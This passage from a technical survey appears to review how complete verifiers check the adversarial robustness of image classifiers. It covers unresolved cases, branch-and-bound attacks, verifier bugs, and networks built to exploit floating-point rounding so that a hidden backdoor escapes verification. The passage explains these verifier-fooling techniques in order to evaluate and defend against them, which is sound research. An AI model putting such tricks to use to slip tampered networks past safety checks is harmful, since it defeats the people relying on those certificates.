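The average remainder fell from 8.9 points in 2021 to 3.0 in 2025. BICCOS took between 2 and 18 seconds per image on average, while SDP-FO took more than 20 hours. The SDP-FO column comes from the original paper, which used a different sample of images, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little.

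On five of the seven networks, two or three of the 200 images now remain unresolved. The choice of those 200 images creates more uncertainty than this, since an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points at that sample size. For these networks and these values of ε, exact verification has largely confirmed the accuracy measured with PGD.

CNN-B-Adv is the exception. It has the highest PGD accuracy of the six CIFAR-10 networks, but 21 of its 200 images are still unsettled, so its exact robust accuracy on this sample lies between 54.5% and 65.0%. A quoted figure of 65% could be up to 10.5 points too high.

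A large remainder can be due more to the verifier than to the network. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines bound propagation with semidefinite programming and reports separate tests, whose figures are not comparable with those in the table. On one large convolutional MNIST network, Beta-CROWN and BICCOS proved no images robust, while SDP-CROWN proved 79.5%, with an upper bound of 84%. On a CIFAR-10 network, the two older methods proved 3% and SDP-CROWN 49.5%, with an upper bound of 59.5%. On a fully connected MNIST network, however, SDP-CROWN proved only 32.5%, compared with 41% for an older verifier.

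### Searching the remainder for adversarial examples

Some images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. A better verifier can prove more of these robust, but others may have adversarial examples that a better attack would find.

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns branch and bound into such an attack, called BaB-Attack. PGD searches over images, while BaB-Attack searches over activation patterns, meaning which ReLUs are on and which are off. This can help when PGD gets stuck. On the steep one-ReLU network, PGD is stuck at x = 0 because the ReLU is off there, but a search over patterns also tries the case where it is on, and in that case the margin falls steadily to −1 at x = 1.

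A real network has far too many patterns to try them all. BaB-Attack first runs fast attacks and uses the patterns of the most promising altered images to guide its search, even if none of those images fools the network. It then fixes many ReLUs at once to reach a complete pattern quickly, or keeps most of a good pattern and searches over the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on images that no verifier could prove robust and on which AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts both failed. They report that it found adversarial examples that these attacks missed, and that it was faster and more successful than solving the attack problem with a general MILP solver.

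So even images that survive much stronger attacks than most papers use can have adversarial examples, and counting the remainder as robust would be a mistake. However, the success rate on these images doesn't apply to the remainder of other networks, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult cases. The attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, so an evaluator can run it and the proof search with the same tool.

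### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The results in the table are for ε = 2/255, but most claims about empirical defenses on CIFAR-10 are for 8/255. Published checks of adversarially trained networks at 8/255 are rare, and the most direct figure still appears to be from 2018. The network that Xiao and colleagues trained without the stability penalty had a PGD accuracy of 31.28% and a verified accuracy of 7.09%. The difference of 24.19 points means that more than three quarters of the images that survived PGD were not verified.

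Today's verifiers would probably settle more of these images, since they are much faster than the 2018 MILP verifier, which had only 120 seconds per image. But this network was already easier to verify than one trained with plain adversarial training. It is also small and classified only about half of the unaltered images correctly. In 2026, Melis and colleagues still described adversarially trained networks as generally difficult to certify. For a large defended network without any proofs, the exact robust accuracy could in principle be anywhere from zero to its accuracy under attack.

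Checking such a network at 2/255 is easier but can only refute the claim at 8/255, not confirm it.

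## When can the check itself mislead?

A complete verifier proves a statement about a mathematical description of a network. The proof can mislead an evaluator if the real network rounds its numbers, if the verifier's code has a bug, if the description leaves out part of the defense, or if the evaluator applies a result from a small network to a large one.

### Rounding errors

The constraints in a MILP describe a network that adds and multiplies exactly. Deployed networks usually compute in single-precision floating point, which keeps about seven decimal digits and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In double precision, both give 1. Most verifiers also round, because exact arithmetic would be too slow.

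Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to find adversarial images for inputs that a verifier had certified. They trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues. The MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues proved 94.63% of the MNIST images robust at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Jia and Rinard then drew 32 certified images from each dataset and processed each one in three steps:

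1. Darken the image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor, and search for the factor at which the proof only just succeeds. The verifier still certifies the darkened image, but no longer does so if the factor drops by a tiny amount, ideally 10⁻⁷.
2. Use the solver to find an allowed change to the darkened image that brings the margin almost to zero.
3. Add random noise of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of the altered image. Keep the noise whenever it lowers the margin that the real network computes.

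The solver completed the first two steps in time for 18 MNIST images and 26 CIFAR-10 images. Jia and Rinard then attacked five ways of computing the same network. The table shows how many images they attacked successfully.

| Implementation | MNIST, out of 18 | CIFAR-10, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, standard convolution | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
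| Graphics card, standard convolution | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd convolution | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution is a fast algorithm whose rounding errors are about a hundred times larger than those of the other four, which probably explains its high counts.

Each successful attack disproves a certificate, but only for an image that Jia and Rinard had darkened to the edge of robustness. They did not show that any original test image had a false certificate, so their attack gives little reason to distrust the 94.63% as an estimate.

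Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on ordinary test images. The certifier bounds how fast a network's scores can change with the input, and the threat model limits the L2 distance. On three image classifiers, a PGD search found no certified test image that the rounded network misclassified within the usual distance. This is reassuring but doesn't fully carry over to complete verifiers. Murray's certifier underestimates robustness, so its certificates have some slack that can absorb rounding errors, while a complete verifier certifies images right up to the boundary.

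### Networks built to fool a verifier

Rounding becomes a serious problem when someone designs a network to exploit it. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network with one unit that in effect computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is about 10¹⁷. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that adds the 1 to ω first gets 0, because rounding removes the 1. The unit therefore acts as a switch that is on in the deployed network and off in the solver's calculation.

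Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings of such a network with three different MILP solvers. An adversarial example existed for every setting, but all three solvers always reported that there was none. Spreading the huge weight over 20 or 50 layers of moderate weights made the trick harder to notice, and the verifier still gave the wrong answer in nearly all cases.

They then built the switch into the certified MNIST network on which Tjeng and colleagues had found an exact error rate of 4.38% at ε = 0.1. If the top-left pixel, black in every MNIST image, gets brighter than 0.05, the altered network shifts its answer by one digit. An attacker may brighten that pixel by up to 0.1, so the exact robust accuracy is 0%. The verifier again returned an error rate of 4.38%, or a robust accuracy of 95.62%.

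An attack on the deployed network would probably have exposed this backdoor. An evaluator who sets the top-left pixel to a random value between 0 and 0.1 triggers the switch half the time. Accuracy under attack would then be far below the verified accuracy, which is impossible if the proofs are correct. A backdoor that needs a particular pattern in many pixels would be much harder to find this way.

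Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by about one part in a billion before verification, so that the two huge weights no longer cancel. In about half the cases the switch then stays off permanently, so the slightly changed network is safe to approve. In one test where the switch still worked, the verifier found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The same noise left the original network's accuracy at 98.11% and did not change the verifier's answer for any test image. They offer this only as a defense against their own attack and expect others to be possible.

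Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden backdoors that depend on the computer rather than the image. One network classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly when a graphics card processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one, because the batch size changed the order of the additions. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed a backdoor that depends on numerical precision. Even the verifiers that account for their own rounding missed it, because they bound the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and the backdoor appears only when the network's arithmetic is rounded.

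Murray's certifier also failed on a tampered network. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. A search found adversarial images for 24 of the certified images. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it found them for 370 images, 7.9% of those certified.

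These attacks matter most when a defense's developer supplies the weights and benefits from a good result. They are much less of a risk when the evaluator trains the network from published code.

### Bugs in verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can also make a verifier give false proofs. These errors are hard to notice because when one tool certifies an image and no other tool or attack finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the certificate is correct. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built networks with known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a point near the edge of the allowed set and trained the network to misclassify it, while adversarial training removed the adversarial examples that attacks could find. They kept a counterexample only if neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found one. This left 206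 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

The networks also show how wrong an attack accuracy can be. Tjeng and colleagues had only described how to make a network look more robust than it is, but Zhou and colleagues trained such networks. On the inputs with hidden counterexamples, the attack accuracy is 100% and the exact robust accuracy is 0%. In two networks they examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 away from a point that the network classified correctly. The inputs are vectors of at most 75 random numbers, so these results are little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such networks.

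Three well-known verifiers certified inputs that had hidden counterexamples:

- When they split on activations, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all ten such inputs on two networks with average pooling.
- The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 such inputs on one network with tanh units and two vision transformers.

The first two tools agreed because both computed bounds with the same library, which had a bug that the developers have since fixed. The library assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width and returned wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. A second verifier is therefore a weak check if it uses the same code as the first. The cause of Marabou's errors remained unknown. None of the tools certified an instance with a hidden counterexample on the ReLU networks without pooling, which resemble most of the networks in the published checks of adversarial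 training.

The yearly verification competition now includes tests of this kind. In the 2025 set, every instance had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any claimed proof as a likely bug. The 2026 competition also used networks that encode logical formulas with known answers. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances. NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a new, unfinished tool, had 955. Five of the thirteen tools had none. These counts mix false proofs with faulty counterexamples, and they can't include false proofs that no tool refuted.

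### Guarding against false answers

A counterexample is easy to check by running the altered image through the deployed network, but the result can depend on the tolerance used. Earlier competitions accepted images slightly outside the allowed set to make up for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could give a robust input a counterexample, so that two contradictory answers both counted as correct. The 2026 rules allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ only on the network's output. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance still earns points but can't refute another tool's proof.

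If the deployed system reads 8-bit images, the evaluator must also round the counterexample to valid pixel values. A change of 0.1 equals 25.5 of the 255 steps, so it must be rounded down to 25 to stay within the allowed set. A counterexample close to the decision boundary may stop working after rounding.

Proofs need a safety margin, so the evaluator can require the network's margin to stay above a small positive number τ rather than above zero. For the shallow one-ReLU network, whose smallest margin is 0.25, a τ of 0.001 does not change the result. The darkened images of Jia and Rinard would fail this stricter test. If an attack on the deployed network finds a working counterexample for an image that fails, as theirs did for some of these, the network is not robust on that image. Otherwise the evaluator should count the image with the timeouts.

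No fixed τ is safe for every network, because tampered weights can magnify rounding errors enormously. Murray uses the weights to calculate how far rounding could move the scores for any input in the allowed set, and requires the margin to exceed this amount as well. This certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. However, it handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and Jia and Rinard warn that adding similar error terms to an exact verifier could make its problems much harder to solve.

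They also suggest avoiding rounding errors. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀ · s₁. As long as this step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Binarized networks are an extreme example of this, so a verifier can easily match what the deployed network computes.

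Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so they can't yet replace specialised verifiers.

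Checkable proofs, such as Marabou's certificates, guard against errors in the verifier's search. Checking a proof would not reveal that the verifier had translated a layer wrongly, unless the checker also repeated the translation. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing proof-producing method works with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal.

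### Defenses that a verifier can't fully encode

A proof covers only the part of the defense that the evaluator has encoded. The MILP method needs a piecewise-linear network and a set of allowed changes defined by linear constraints. A ReLU network still meets the first condition after adversarial training, which changes only the weights. Rounding the pixels before classification can also be encoded, using a binary variable for each threshold that a pixel might cross. Exact verification of thermometer encoding should therefore be possible on a small network, even though the encoding's gradients are useless to an attacker.

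Smooth activations such as tanh and sigmoid are harder to verify than ReLU. Splitting a ReLU gives two linear pieces, but a tanh is still curved after every split, so its bounds tighten without becoming exact. α,β-CROWN supports these functions and transformers. Its proofs are valid if its bounds are, but it may never finish on an image whose smallest margin is almost zero.

When a defense transforms its inputs at random, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as robust. The ICLR 2018 defense that randomly resizes and pads each image behaves like a different network on every run. Fixing the random choice gives an ordinary network, but a proof for that network doesn't cover other choices. If the defense averages its scores over 30 random choices, the verifier has to handle 30 copies of the network at once. For the small convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, that would be 144,120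 ReLUs.

Purification defenses such as PixelDefend clean each image with a generative model before classifying it, often through a long iterative search. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber et al., 2018) proposes a defense with a related structure, which has one generative model per digit and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. To find the best reproduction, it tries 8,000 random points per model and then takes 50 gradient steps. A complete verifier would have to encode this entire search. Schott and colleagues instead derived a formula for a distance within which their defense is robust. The formula assumes that the search finds the best reproduction, which they support with experiments but don't prove.

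Verifying only the classifier behind a purifier can mislead. The purifier may repair an altered image that would fool the classifier alone, in which case the check underestimates the defense. The purifier may also enlarge a small change beyond the size the proof covers.

Detectors, which reject suspicious images, are easier to encode if they are ReLU networks. The evaluator adds the condition that the detector accepts the image, and the solver looks for an accepted image that the classifier mislabels. Without this condition, the solver might return images that the detector would reject, and the defense would look weaker than it is. Counter-Attack, the detector proposed by Marro and Lombardi, runs an attack on every incoming image, so it is as hard to encode as a purifier.

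### Changes outside the threat model

Schott and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The best known attack within that limit left the network with 88.79% accuracy. But when Schott and colleagues measured changes by L2 distance or by the number of altered pixels (L0), the smallest changes that fooled the network were about as small as those that fooled undefended networks.

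A proof of robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 doesn't rule out attacks measured in other norms. It covers every change with an L2 length of at most 0.3, because no single pixel can then change by more than 0.3. It doesn't cover every longer change. For example, brightening two pixels by 0.5 each gives an L2 length of only about 0.71, but both pixels exceed the L-infinity limit. The proof also doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white, which is the smallest possible L0 change.

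Schott and colleagues say that the network is not much better than one that turns each pixel fully black or white before classification. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across a threshold of 0.5. An attacker allowed to change a few pixels by more than 0.5 can easily push them across it.

The choice of ε also affects which defense looks better. Under L-infinity attacks, the network of Mądry and colleagues did better at ε = 0.3, but a version of Schott and colleagues' own defense would have done better at ε = 0.35. An evaluator should therefore check several distances and every threat model that matters for the intended use. A MILP can encode an L0 limit with one extra binary variable per pixel, which marks whether the attacker has changed it. This adds 784 variables for an MNIST image, so the check may take much longer.

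### From small networks to large ones

Many defended networks are too large for an exact check at the claimed ε. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2017 that checking a small network is still useful, because a defense that is useless on a large network would probably fail on a small one too. Only defenses that pass the small check would then deserve further work.

The argument is most convincing for defenses that only mask gradients. Defensive distillation, for example, has no obvious mechanism for moving the nearest adversarial example further from the input, so a small distilled network should fail the check.

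A pass is weaker evidence when more useless defenses also pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 proposed defenses work on large networks, and that the small check passes 9 of those 10 and rejects 72 of the other 90. Then 27 defenses pass, of which 9 work on large networks, and 73 fail, of which one does. A fail would be strong evidence against a defense, while a pass would raise its chances of working on large networks from 10% to 33%.

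A failed check is evidence against a defense in general only if good defenses also work on small networks, which the argument of Carlini and colleagues does not establish. Adversarial training, for example, can fail when the network is small enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest convolutional MNIST network against PGD, it predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave an accurate classifier. Larger versions of the network became robust. A failed check therefore refutes the claim for the network tested, but the defense might still work with more capacity.

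Some methods also pass an exact check on a small network and fail elsewhere. Random-start FGSM training passed the exact MNIST check at ε = 0.1, but on CIFAR-10 it suffered catastrophic overfitting at ε = 10/255. This failure can't be explained by network size alone, because the data and the threat model changed too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced catastrophic overfitting in a network with a single convolutional layer, so an evaluator would have found the problem on a small network with the right data and ε.

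Turning pixels black or white protects MNIST digits but may not protect photographs. Photographs contain many intermediate values, and at ε = 8/255 an attacker can flip any pixel with a brightness between about 0.47 and 0.53. The defense also removes much of the detail that a classifier needs. A proof on MNIST would be correct but would be little evidence of robustness on photographs.

PGD adversarial training is the best example of a small check that predicted later results. In 2017, it raised the exact distance 4.2-fold on a network with 72 ReLUs. By 2025, verifiers had confirmed most of the PGD accuracy of much larger networks, although mostly at small ε. This is only one success, so it doesn't show how often small checks give the right answer.

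An evaluator can make the extrapolation safer by training the defense at several network sizes, with a few random seeds for each, while keeping the data and ε the same as in the original claim. If exact robust accuracy stays close to attack accuracy as the networks grow, it is more plausible that the two will also be close at the next size up. If the gap widens, the evaluator should first count the timeouts, because larger networks are harder to verify.
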